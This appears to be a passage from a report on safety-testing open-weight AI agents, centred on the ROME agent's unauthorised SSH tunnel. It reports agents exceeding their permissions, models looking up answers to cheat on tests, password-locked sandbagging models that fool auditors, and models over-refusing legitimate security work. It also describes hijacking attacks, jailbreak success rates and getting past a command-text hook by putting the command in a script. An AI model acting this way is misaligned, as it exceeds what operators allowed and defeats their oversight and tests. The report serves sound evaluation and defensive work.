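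The number of runs limits what the developer can conclude. If *n* independent runs contain no violation, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below

3 / *n*

The 300 clean runs in the earlier ROME example would therefore be consistent with a violation rate of almost 1%. If users gave the agent 100,000 tasks a day, it could commit nearly a thousand violations. To show that the rate is under one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 clean runs. AISI estimated the cost of a solved hacking task at $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 30,000 runs would cost about $184,000 or $8,400, which an established company can afford but a small research group perhaps can't.

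The result also depends on the agent framework, and others may run the weights in a framework the developer has never seen. The developer should run the test in at least two frameworks and in the most permissive mode of each, because some deployers will choose that mode.

Misconduct can also distort capability scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular recorded instruction violations in one set of evaluations and successful multistage attacks in another. If an agent finds the answer to a puzzle online, its score overstates its skill, but the developer learns something about its conduct. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues tried to prevent this by blocking websites that held solutions, and they saw no cheating through the browser.

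#### Hijacking

Agents read emails, web pages and files written by strangers, and any of these can contain instructions planted by an attacker. If the agent follows those instructions instead of its user's, the attacker has hijacked it. A refusal test misses this danger because the user's request is harmless.

CAISI built a private test called HijackEval, in which a model works as an office assistant with simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hid instructions for four malicious tasks in this material. To imitate an attacker who practises first, it tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model using one set of cases, picked the most effective, and then measured its success on a separate set. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

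CAISI then used software that invents new attacks and improves them against a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than the other open models in the comparison, but not as long as the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so the ranking is tentative.

Testing an open-weight agent against new attacks is closer to what it will face after release than testing it against known ones. An attacker who wants to hijack a closed model has to experiment on the developer's servers, where the developer may notice. With open weights, the attacker can practise on a private copy for weeks, and an attack that works there will probably work on every other copy of the same version. A perfect score against known attacks is therefore a minimum requirement for release, and the developer should also report how many new attacks were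 tried before one succeeded.

### Independent tests of open models

Developers have an interest in good safety test results, and some publish no results at all. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without a safety framework, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI found no published results from the company on hacking, hijacking or refusals. Outsiders therefore did most of the public safety testing, after the weights were released.

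| Tester | Model | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, reported by The Next Web | GLM-5.2 | Hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses | No refusals |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 tasks in building working exploits | No refusals |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more, and in more detail, than American models |
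| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 hacking tasks | Refused occasionally, and complied when asked again |

The first two rows seem to contradict each other. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused nothing, while CAISI found that it refused most malicious requests, even when the tester used publicly known tricks to bypass its refusals. The third row suggests an explanation. CAISI's 30 requests each stated a criminal purpose in a single message. The exploit tasks gave the model a flawed program and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could, over up to 300 messages, and the model never stopped. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognise malicious wording more than malicious work, but recognising malicious work is more useful in an agent because agents spend their time doing work.

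Models that refuse too broadly can block legitimate security work. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test on it, and similar restrictions kept Hugging Face from using closed models to investigate its own break-in. Refusals also distort comparisons of ability, so CAISI measured the capabilities of closed models with their outside filters switched off.

Closed models also have weaknesses. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (phrasings that get past a model's refusals on almost any subject) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least repair their models after release.

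#### Comparing abilities

To judge what a release adds, a tester has to put models on a common scale, although they have often taken different tests. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability *θ*ᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales them so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If a model with a 50% chance of completing a task gained 400 points, its chance would rise to about 91%. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which matches the four-month lag that AISI found on its narrow tasks.

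Individual tests show the gaps more directly. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages, and gives credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. A few weeks later, CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32%, apparently on the same test.

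GLM-5.3 raised the open-weight record again in August. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and gave selected security partners controlled access to it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, so CAISI's separate finding in September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking deserves more weight. Because the record changes this often, a comparison made at the start of a two-month release process may be out of date by the end. The developer should repeat the comparison in the last week but leave its absolute limit unchanged.

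#### What these tests leave out

None of the government results above measures the worst case. CAISI left the safeguards in the weights active and tested no modified versions. It describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI didn't adapt its setup to get the most out of the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

AISI's simulated networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes attacks easier than on a well-guarded system. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. A developer needs to know which, because another agent framework might fix poor planning within weeks of release, while missing knowledge could take longer to supply.

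Test results also depend on the size of the task. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests, from short technical problems to open-ended searches for unknown flaws in real software. The model did best on the short problems. A developer that tested only short problems would overrate its model's ability to carry out attacks independently. Testing only long attacks might miss how much the model could help a person who does the planning.

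In the July statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei argues that mandatory testing would work only if it were global, and that China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too. The American government's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of leading models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far. For now, developers decide whether their open agents are tested before release.

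### Safeguards inside the weights

If tests show that a model is too dangerous to publish, the developer can withhold it or try to make it safer. A separate filter, such as Shieldstral from the French AI company Mistral, can check text and images against written rules. It won't help much against misuse, though, because whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter. A safeguard meant to keep working after release therefore has to be in the weights.

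Researchers usually measure how long such a safeguard lasts by counting fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. The figures below come from Casper and colleagues, except those for modular training.

| Safeguard | Retraining it has withstood | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the original training data | Thousands of steps in the best cases | Under 1% of training computation in one study, and the loss of harmless documents |
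| Unlearning | Often only dozens of steps | Possible damage to related, harmless knowledge |
| Tamper-resistant training | A few hundred steps at most in outside tests | Often a large loss of general knowledge and fluency |
| Modular training | No figure in Anthropic's statement | No figure in Anthropic's statement |

#### Filtering

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when it is trained on trillions of words. If the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before pretraining, the model never learns it, and an attacker has to teach it from scratch. In a 2025 study, O'Brien and other researchers screened the data in several stages, which kept the computation low. Their filtering greatly reduced the model's knowledge of biological threats, but it also removed many harmless documents.

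Filtering worked much less well for gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which was about as good at general tasks but was trained on the full datasets. After they stopped both models from refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. One likely reason is that halving a dataset still leaves many copies of the same facts elsewhere. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works depends heavily on how a developer does it, and that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly.

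Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered model a textbook or scientific paper along with each question, it could answer questions about biological threats. An agent with a browser can find such documents on its own. It might be worse at searching than a model that knows the field, as people without training usually are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

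#### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further so that it gives useless answers about a chosen subject but performs normally on others. This takes far less compute than repeating pretraining with cleaner data. But the knowledge often seems to remain in the weights, since a short period of retraining brings it back. Some researchers have instead tried teaching models false facts about dangerous procedures, but the false beliefs don't carry over reliably to new questions and can disturb true beliefs.

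In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates hostile fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack makes little progress. Inventors of these methods often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but other researchers who attacked the same kinds of safeguard usually broke them much sooner. Casper and colleagues suspect that each method prepares a model for too narrow a range of attacks. Developers therefore have good reason to let outsiders test a safeguard before relying on it, ideally people who want to break it.

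Even the safeguards that withstand the most fine-tuning can be removed for very little money. Casper and colleagues say that several thousand steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they aren't sure that collecting the training examples would be much of an obstacle either. With a budget in the millions, the attacker in OpenAI's study could afford tens of thousands of such attempts. These safeguards won't stop a well-funded group, but they can stop a curious user with no technical skill and may keep a model from losing its safeguards by accident.

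#### Modular training

In modular training, the developer tries to keep what the model learns about a dangerous field in a separate part of the network. The developer could then leave that part out of the public weights and keep the complete model for approved users, such as vaccine researchers. With ordinary filtering, it would have to train two models to do this.

In Anthropic's statement, Amodei mentions recent work by Anthropic and AE Studio, a software and research company, as one of several methods that may prove promising for open models. The method puts knowledge of a field in a separate module that can be removed before release. Its success would depend on how cleanly that knowledge separates, because anything the shared part of the network learns about the field would also be in the public weights. An attacker could still train the public version on new material. If a model without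 its biology module relearns biology no faster than a model that never read about it, the method protects as well as filtering biology out of the training data and wastes less data.

### Why these safeguards suit agents badly

All four methods were designed mainly for dangerous knowledge, and they suit biology fairly well. Most people who want help with a spreadsheet or a program never need to know how to grow a virus, so a developer can remove that knowledge without disappointing many users.

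Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data, because repairing a security flaw involves most of the steps in an attack. An agent has to find the flaw, understand how an attacker could use it, and check that the repaired program withstands the attack. A developer that removed everything useful to an attacker would have little left to train a programming agent on. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence in software as an unsolved problem for data filtering.

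The gpt-oss results also suggest that specialised hacking knowledge may not be the main limit on what an agent can do. The model barely improved when given 264 puzzles to practise on, and it failed mainly because it managed long tasks badly. Any developer that makes its agent more persistent and better with tools will probably also make it better at hacking, even if the training data contain nothing about security. Filtering the data can't prevent this, because persistence isn't learned from particular documents that could be removed.

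Good conduct is harder still to protect. An agent that respects its permissions differs from one that doesn't in behavior, not knowledge. ROME needed only ordinary knowledge of SSH to open its tunnel, which every system administrator has and a programming agent needs for legitimate work. A developer can filter virology out of the training data, but can't do the same with "opening tunnels without permission". Casper and colleagues report that filtering can build lasting safeguards when it covers a whole field of science, but not when it targets simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests.

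Developers teach a model how to behave mostly through examples and rewards late in training, as the ROME team did with its safety scenarios. A later user can change that behaviour in the same way, perhaps unintentionally. For example, a company might fine-tune an agent on its own programming tasks and reward it only for passing tests. That reward doesn't favour asking for permission, and if asking sometimes makes the agent run out of time, the training will gradually discourage it.

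This company isn't an attacker, though, and presumably wants its agent to stay within its permissions. Safeguards against accidents only have to survive the user's ordinary changes, which is much easier than stopping deliberate misuse by the person running the model. Controls outside the model also help prevent accidents, since a careful user will leave them on. A developer can ship the agent framework with outbound connections blocked and risky commands disabled, and most users will probably keep the defaults.

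A developer can also test whether the agent still behaves the same way after users compress or fine-tune it. The ROME team could have run the same 3,000 jobs in a sealed sandbox with the original weights, a 4-bit version and a version fine-tuned on a few thousand harmless programming tasks. If none of the three had tried to open a connection, the rate of attempts for each would probably be below one in 1,000 jobs. If only the fine-tuned version had tried, the team could have used the model card to warn users to repeat the test after any training of their own.

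## Inspecting a released model from outside

The ROME team has not published a count of how often the finished agent tries to open connections. Anyone with the weights can make that count, and the case for open release relies partly on people doing so. How well an outsider can tell whether the agent still tends to open unauthorised connections depends on which parts of the model and its training they can use.

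| Access | What an outsider can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | How often the current version attempts connections when its commands run in the outsider's own sandbox | Whether the provider has since changed the model; what earlier versions did |
| Weights | The same rate for an exact, permanent copy; the effect of compression or further training; activity inside the network | Where the habit came from |
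| Training framework and tasks | Whether more training with a reward based only on tests makes connections more frequent; whether certain tasks trigger them | What happened in the original runs |
| Original logs | Whether the model wrote the tunnel command, how often, and whether it helped attempts pass | What the published weights do now |

Hosted access is more useful here than it sounds, because the tester can run the agent's commands in any sandbox while the model runs on the provider's servers. But providers retire versions. The researchers behind *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tied every test of a closed model to a dated version, and ran both versions when a provider retired one mid-experiment. With downloaded weights, this problem disappears. (For ROME, hosted access isn't an option, since no provider on Hugging Face offered it.)

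The word "still" is a problem at every level because it implies a comparison with an earlier rate, and the team never published the rate from before safety training. An outsider can set an upper bound on the current rate but can't show that it has fallen.

### Running the agent and counting

An outsider who has the weights can run the conduct test described earlier by giving ROME ordinary jobs and logging its connection attempts from outside the sandbox. Open internet access would be dangerous, but blocking every connection may hide the behaviour, because an agent whose first attempt fails may never go on to build a tunnel. A decoy server that accepts every connection but forwards no traffic avoids both problems. Before starting, the outsider should order the agent to open a tunnel and check that the log records it. If the test covers mining, some sandboxes should also have a GPU, since the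 original agent had access to several.

Someone then has to read the transcripts, because a score alone doesn't show how the agent got its answer. CAISI did this for 40 hacking puzzles and found that GPT-5 had looked up solutions online three times and OpenAI's o3 once. It found no cases among the other models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, but 40 puzzles are too few to draw conclusions about rare behaviour.

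The earlier rule of 3/*n* is an approximation. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of trajectories, *n* independent runs all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To exclude the rate *p* at 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05, which requires

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 trajectories, *n* is 29,956, or about 30,000 clean runs.

An outsider can estimate a budget for this from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which reports 21,730 agent attempts that cost about $40,000 and used 2.5 billion tokens. That is $1.84 and 115,000 tokens per attempt. The last column of the table assumes that one H100, a common data-centre GPU, processes 10,000 of ROME's tokens per second, counting both input and output.

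| Rate to exclude | Clean runs | Tokens | Cost at Kapoor and colleagues' average | GPU time for ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 34 million | $550 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 345 million | $5,500 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3.4 billion | $55,000 | 4 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 34 billion | $551,000 | 40 days |

A university group could run the 30,000-attempt test on ROME for a few thousand dollars plus staff time. Four days on one H100 would cost about $240 at $2.50 an hour, or $2,400 if the real speed is ten times lower. The sandboxes would add roughly $800 if each attempt used two processor cores for 20 minutes at 4 cents per core-hour. The earlier estimates of $8,400 and $184,000 were for hacking tasks on much larger models. For a commercial model, the test would cost $55,000, about seventy times the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks,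 which *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts at about $800.

Most public safety tests are much smaller than this. StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, has 313 prompts. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of passing without a failure. The largest set that paper reviews has 2,100 prompts, and a perfect score on it rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 700.

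The calculation can go wrong in two ways. First, some runs may include an unauthorised connection. If one does, the outsider needs about 47,000 runs in total, with no second such connection, to exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000. Even an agent whose true rate is 1 in 30,000 has a 63% chance of making at least one unauthorised connection in 30,000 runs.

The other problem is that repeated runs of the same task aren't independent evidence. Suppose one task in 1,000 triggers the behaviour, and the agent shows it in a tenth of its attempts at that task, so the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. An outsider who runs the 200 public tasks of Terminal-Bench Pro 150 times each also gets 30,000 runs, but there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 tasks is a trigger, in which case no run will show the behaviour. Running 30,000 different tasks once each would catch it 95% of the time. The ROME team has a large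 stock of suitable tasks but hasn't published it.

### Finding a rare behaviour with fewer runs

Weights allow some shortcuts. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and higher scores make a token more likely. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to exaggerate whatever a round of training changed. The tester runs the model from before the training alongside the one from after it and chooses each token using

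amplified score = after + *α* × (after − before)

where *α* sets the strength. If training raised one token's score by 2 and left another's alone, an *α* of 1 multiplies the odds of the first against the second by a further 7.4. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried this on a small Llama model trained on medical advice, 5% of it bad. The model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 replies. With *α* at 0.3, it did so once in 30, which takes about 90 replies to detect instead of 30,000.

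Amplification makes a behaviour easier to find by making it more frequent, so it can't be used to measure how often the behaviour normally occurs. An outsider who finds an agent opening a tunnel this way still has to count how often the unamplified agent does so. Goodfire's examples were also single chatbot replies, and exaggerated choices might well derail an agent over hundreds of steps.

For ROME, an outsider would want checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from just before and just after the safety training, but the "before" checkpoint is missing. According to *Let It Flow*, the team made its safe trajectories for use in supervised and reinforcement learning, alongside everything else the agent was learning, so even Alibaba may not have a pair of checkpoints that differ only in safety training. The best public substitute for the "before" checkpoint is a Qwen3 model of the same design.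 Comparing ROME with that model would exaggerate the effects of all of ROME's training, most of which has nothing to do with network connections.

A simpler comparison needs only the text the models produce. The outsider gives two models the same tasks and has a third model describe how their commands differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that this worked about as well as comparing features inside the networks. But a fixed set of tasks can miss rare differences, so Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* uses an investigating agent that writes its own prompts and follows up on anything odd.

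Testers can also extrapolate, by estimating how likely each of a few hundred prompts is to produce the behaviour and using the riskiest ones to predict the worst case among tens of thousands. The error table in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests that such forecasts are rough. With 1,000 test prompts, the better of the paper's two methods was off by a factor of three or more on average, which is accurate enough to decide whether a larger test is worth running.

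#### Reading activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes text. An outsider could record them while ROME writes commands that open unauthorised connections and while it writes ordinary commands, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe responds during a normal job, the agent may be close to doing something it shouldn't, even if it doesn't do it. One risk is that the probe has only learned to recognise SSH, which a programming agent uses legitimately every day.

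Access to a model's activations has so far helped auditors less than one might hope. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden habit, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then examined each model with different tools and made ten guesses at the habit.

| Investigator's tools | Correct guess among the ten |
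|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second model that starts many replies for the target to finish | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Two popular ways of translating activations into readable concepts gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tools only read and wrote text, but some of them still depend on open weights in practice. For example, a tester who wants a model to continue raw text outside the chat format has to control the exact input, which many hosted services don't allow.

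### Retraining to find a cause

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) is probably the most complete outside investigation of an open model so far. It examines OLMo 2, for which the Allen Institute for AI had released intermediate checkpoints and training data as well as the final weights. It compares the model before and after direct preference optimisation, a training stage in which the model learns to favour the better reply in each pair.

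They didn't decide in advance what to look for. For each test prompt, they took the average activations for the new model's reply and subtracted those for the old model's reply, which gives a direction of change. For each of a sample of training pairs, they subtracted the rejected reply's activations from the preferred reply's. Then they scored how well the two directions matched:

score = cos(**v**_change, **v**_pair)

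Grouping similar scores revealed several new behaviors. Most were harmless, such as bold titles and longer greetings. But the new model sometimes complied with a harmful request that it otherwise refused if the user added an innocent formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

Xiao and Aranguri measured this on 120 such prompts with 100 replies each. The older checkpoint almost never complied, and the newer one complied 7.6% of the time. Many of the best-matching training pairs were mislabeled, with a reply that complied with a harmful request marked as preferred over one that refused. To test whether these pairs were the cause, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated the training stage.

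| Change to the 378,341 training pairs | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 at random | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 best matches | 2.9% |
| Swap the labels of the 30,000 best matches | 1.7% |
| Remove every pair that used replies from four suspect models | 1.2% |

Removing random pairs made little difference, so the problem came from the labels rather than the amount of data. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing time. Retraining cost more, so Xiao and Aranguri followed up only one of the habits they found.

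An outsider can't do this for ROME, because the training examples are private. But they could use ROLL, ROCK and some new tasks to train the published agent further, reward it only for passing tests, and count the connection attempts made by each saved version. An increase in attempts would support the team's view that reinforcement learning was responsible. Finding no increase would be weaker evidence, because the training might have been too short. In the earlier example, a helpful action that began at 1 in 10,000 needed about 50,000 updates to become common, far more than most outsiders could run.

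### Other faults, and whether anyone fixed them

*AgentCanary* (2026) reports a test closer to the ROME question. It ran twelve models as agents in real computing environments, and some tasks had no attacker, so any harm came from the agent's own decisions. The share of these tasks that ended in an unsafe outcome ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 61.8% for GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The tasks were chosen to expose bad judgement, so these aren't rates for everyday work. Still, the results show that an agent can do harm without an attacker, whereas the red-teaming scenarios the ROME team describes all had a trap planted in the prompt, the repository or the tools.

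In 2025, CAISI tests found that DeepSeek's open models were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American models. This seems not to have deterred many users. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* cites CAISI figures showing that downloads had risen more than 1,000% since January of that year.

There is little public evidence that developers have acted on these findings. Xiao and Aranguri report no response from the Allen Institute, and it isn't clear whether Z.ai or DeepSeek changed anything as a result. Developers may have made improvements without announcing them. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), another outside test of agents, found newer versions safer than older ones in some model families, but the gains were very uneven and no evidence connects them to a particular outside report. The incident laws described earlier require some developers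 to inform officials but don't entitle an outside researcher to a reply. An outsider who found a tunnel in ROME, for example, could post about it on the model's page but might never get an answer.

One advantage of open models is that outsiders don't always have to wait for the developer to investigate a fault. Without the developer's help, Xiao and Aranguri found the fault, traced it and showed which changes to the data would reduce it.

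### How many people look

Microsoft's open letter argued that many people can inspect an open model, but few had downloaded ROME. FutureLivingLab's page showed 62 downloads in the month before June 2026, while gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million a month. If one download in 1,000 led to a safety test, gpt-oss-120b would get 3,000 tests a month and ROME would get one every sixteen months. A web search turns up no independent safety evaluation of ROME, though someone may have done one privately. Readers have only the team's word that it red-teamed the model.

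Outside evaluators do examine heavily used models. CAISI has published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, sometimes within weeks of release. But most of this work measures what a model can do. For Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, CAISI tested hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. A user could not learn from those scores how often the agent exceeds its permissions while fixing an ordinary bug.

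Even the largest public collections have too few runs per model for this purpose. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 attempts from the leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues set up. That is almost exactly the number needed to exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000 for one agent, but the attempts are spread over 54 models. Each model has about 554 attempts on average, and 554 clean runs exclude only rates above about 1 in 185. Only nine of the models appear on all nine benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues published the full logs of their original runs, and searching them for unexpected connections would be useful and inexpensive because it wouldn't require paying to run an agent.

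Openness by itself doesn't seem to make a model safer. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B had the worst result, but the closed Gemini-2.5-Flash and Doubao-Seed-1.6 were also in the high-risk group.

The argument that many people will inspect a released model holds for a few famous models and some of their dangerous abilities. It fails for ROME, and cost can't be the main reason, since the basic test is affordable. A researcher gets more attention for finding a fault in DeepSeek than in an agent that hardly anyone runs. This is partly sensible, because a fault in a little-used model harms few people. But a company may choose an obscure agent because it is small and free, and wrongly assume that somebody has already checked it.

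### Models that behave differently when tested

All of this assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would in use. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested how well auditors cope when it doesn't. One team at Britain's AISI prepared five models, some of which it had trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, with researchers from both AISI and FAR.AI, had to work out which models had been trained to underperform.

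After 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and activations, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three honest models as dishonest and missed one of the dishonest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, which is still worse than guessing. Probes detected one of the dishonest models, but they also reacted to harmless quirks that the first team had planted, such as a fondness for double negatives.

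Training did reveal the hidden abilities. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every dishonest model performed at its full level. Some honest models improved too, so the auditors couldn't rely on this method to identify the dishonest ones. The method also doesn't work for testing conduct. If an outsider trains ROME on an example of opening a tunnel, ROME learns to open tunnels, whatever it was inclined to do before.

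Taylor and colleagues trained their models to deceive auditors, but there is no sign that the ROME team did this or that ROME can recognise a test. A fault like OLMo 2's is more likely. Nobody had hidden that fault, but standard tests missed it because they send harmful requests without the formatting instructions that triggered it. ROME's trigger could be a GPU in the sandbox, a certain package, or the iFlow CLI framework, which its makers planned to shut down in April 2026. An outsider who now tests ROME in another framework is testing a somewhat different agent.

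### What closed developers allow

The developer of a closed model decides who may inspect it and how deeply, and government institutes get the most access. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the British and American institutes ran several closed models through the same simulated company network as Kimi K3. The leading American models completed an average of 28.5 of its 32 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. CAISI has also tested closed models without their outside filters, whereas SaferAI, an independent group, could not finish its hacking test on Claude because of refusals. Outsiders need the developer's agreement to retrain a closed model privately or to compare it with its earlier checkpoints.

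To answer the ROME question about a closed model, a customer could run the 30,000 attempts at commercial prices and get a valid rate for the version offered that month. If the result was bad, the developer could fix the model for every customer at once. Testing ROME is cheaper, anyone can repeat the test on identical weights, and the result holds for as long as people use that file.

Publishing a model's weights does not automatically give outsiders access to its training logs. Whether or not a developer publishes the weights, it can let an outside evaluator read the logs under a confidentiality agreement. If the ROME team did this for the affected episodes, one evaluator could probably determine in a few days whether the model wrote the tunnel command or installed a package that did.

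## Correcting a released model

If a malicious package opened ROME's tunnel, retraining the model would do little good, and the team should have removed the package from its tasks. If the model wrote the tunnel command itself, the fault is in the weights, though a firewall rule may still be the quickest way to block the tunnel. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) analyses a sample of 753 security discussions from 312,868 collected on Hugging Face and GitHub. Developers often solved a problem in one part of an AI system by changing another part, and problems with models and data often had no concrete solution.

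Nguyen and colleagues describe another case of cryptocurrency mining, in which attackers published tampered versions of Ultralytics, a package for computer vision models, that installed hidden miners. Several projects that used the package noticed the mining in their applications. There was nothing wrong with the models, so users could remove the miner by installing a clean version of the package, which is easier than fixing a fault in a model's weights.

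### Three places to make a change

| Place | Who can change it | Main cost | What makes it fail | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone with the files, training hardware and suitable examples | Making and checking the examples | Situations unlike the examples | Further training, or a return to the old file |
| Agent framework | Its maintainer, and users as far as the settings allow | Some programming, and more interruptions for users | A command in a form that the check doesn't recognise | Another framework, or a more permissive mode |
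| Sandbox | Whoever runs the agent | Maintaining network rules, and losing tasks that need the internet | A permitted server that passes traffic on | A looser rule, or running the agent outside the sandbox |

iFlow CLI has hooks, which are checks that run before and after each tool call. A hook could reject any command that opens a reverse SSH tunnel. But if it reads only the text of the command, an agent could get past it by writing the same instruction into a script and running the script. A network rule enforced outside the sandbox applies to the connection itself, however the agent opened it. For ROME's tunnel, the network rule should therefore come first.

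A network rule doesn't change the model's tendencies, and it can't stop the model from doing harm inside the sandbox, such as deleting a project's files. It also doesn't protect someone who downloads ROME and runs it on a laptop without a sandbox. Of the three kinds of correction, only a change to the weights applies wherever the new file is used, though it doesn't affect copies people already have.

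### Retraining on safe trajectories

The ROME team corrected the model's weights using the "golden" trajectories described earlier, in which an agent completes a task while avoiding a hazard planted in it. The team used these trajectories in both supervised training and reinforcement learning.

Supervised training on such a trajectory makes each safe step more likely, which makes everything else the model might have done at that point less likely. In the earlier example, *θ* sets the probability *p* of an unwanted action. An example of the safe alternative adds −ln(1 − *p*) to the training loss, and one training step then moves *θ* by

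−*p*

The push therefore weakens as the action becomes rarer. If the agent starts by taking the action in 10% of attempts, about 90 golden examples reduce that rate to 1%. Reaching 0.1% takes about 1,000 examples, and reaching 0.01% takes about 10,000. These counts are only illustrative, because a real network also learns from similar situations. But the pattern may explain why imitation quickly reduces a common unwanted action and makes slow progress against a rare one.

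Reinforcement learning may be pushing the other way at the same time. In the same example, it pushed the agent towards the helpful action by an average of 0.018 per attempt. A golden example pushes back by 0.1 at the same starting rate, so one golden example for every five or six attempts would keep the rate of the action steady. If a later user trains the model only to pass tests, nothing offsets the push towards the action.

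All this assumes that the golden examples resemble the situations in which the agent misbehaves, which may not be true of the team's planted hazards.

Another part of the team's method could work against the correction. Training examples often include failed commands, so to keep ROME from copying them, the software ignores any turn that ends in a tool error during supervised training. Suppose one of the stronger models that supplied ROME's examples tried to open an outside connection. If the firewall blocked it, the turn would probably have counted as an error, and ROME wouldn't have learned from it. If the connection succeeded, ROME would have learned to do the same unless another filter removed the trajectory. Anyone preparing safe trajectories should check them against the firewall's log as well as the tool's error messages.

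Producing the training data would cost far more than training on it. Suppose a team wants 10,000 golden trajectories of 115,000 tokens each, the average length of an agent attempt in the earlier cost estimates. Training ROME on them once would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 60 GPU-hours on H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed. At $2.50 an hour, that is about $150. Generating the trajectories at the earlier average of $1.84 per attempt would cost $18,400, and people would still have to check that the agent had behaved safely in each one.

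### The evidence for ROME's correction

Neither *Let It Flow* nor the model card includes safety measurements from before and after the correction, so outsiders can't tell whether it worked. The team reports that its first supervised dataset was 70% agent tasks, 15% reasoning and 15% general instructions, but it doesn't give the share of safety examples, so outsiders can't tell how large the correction was either.

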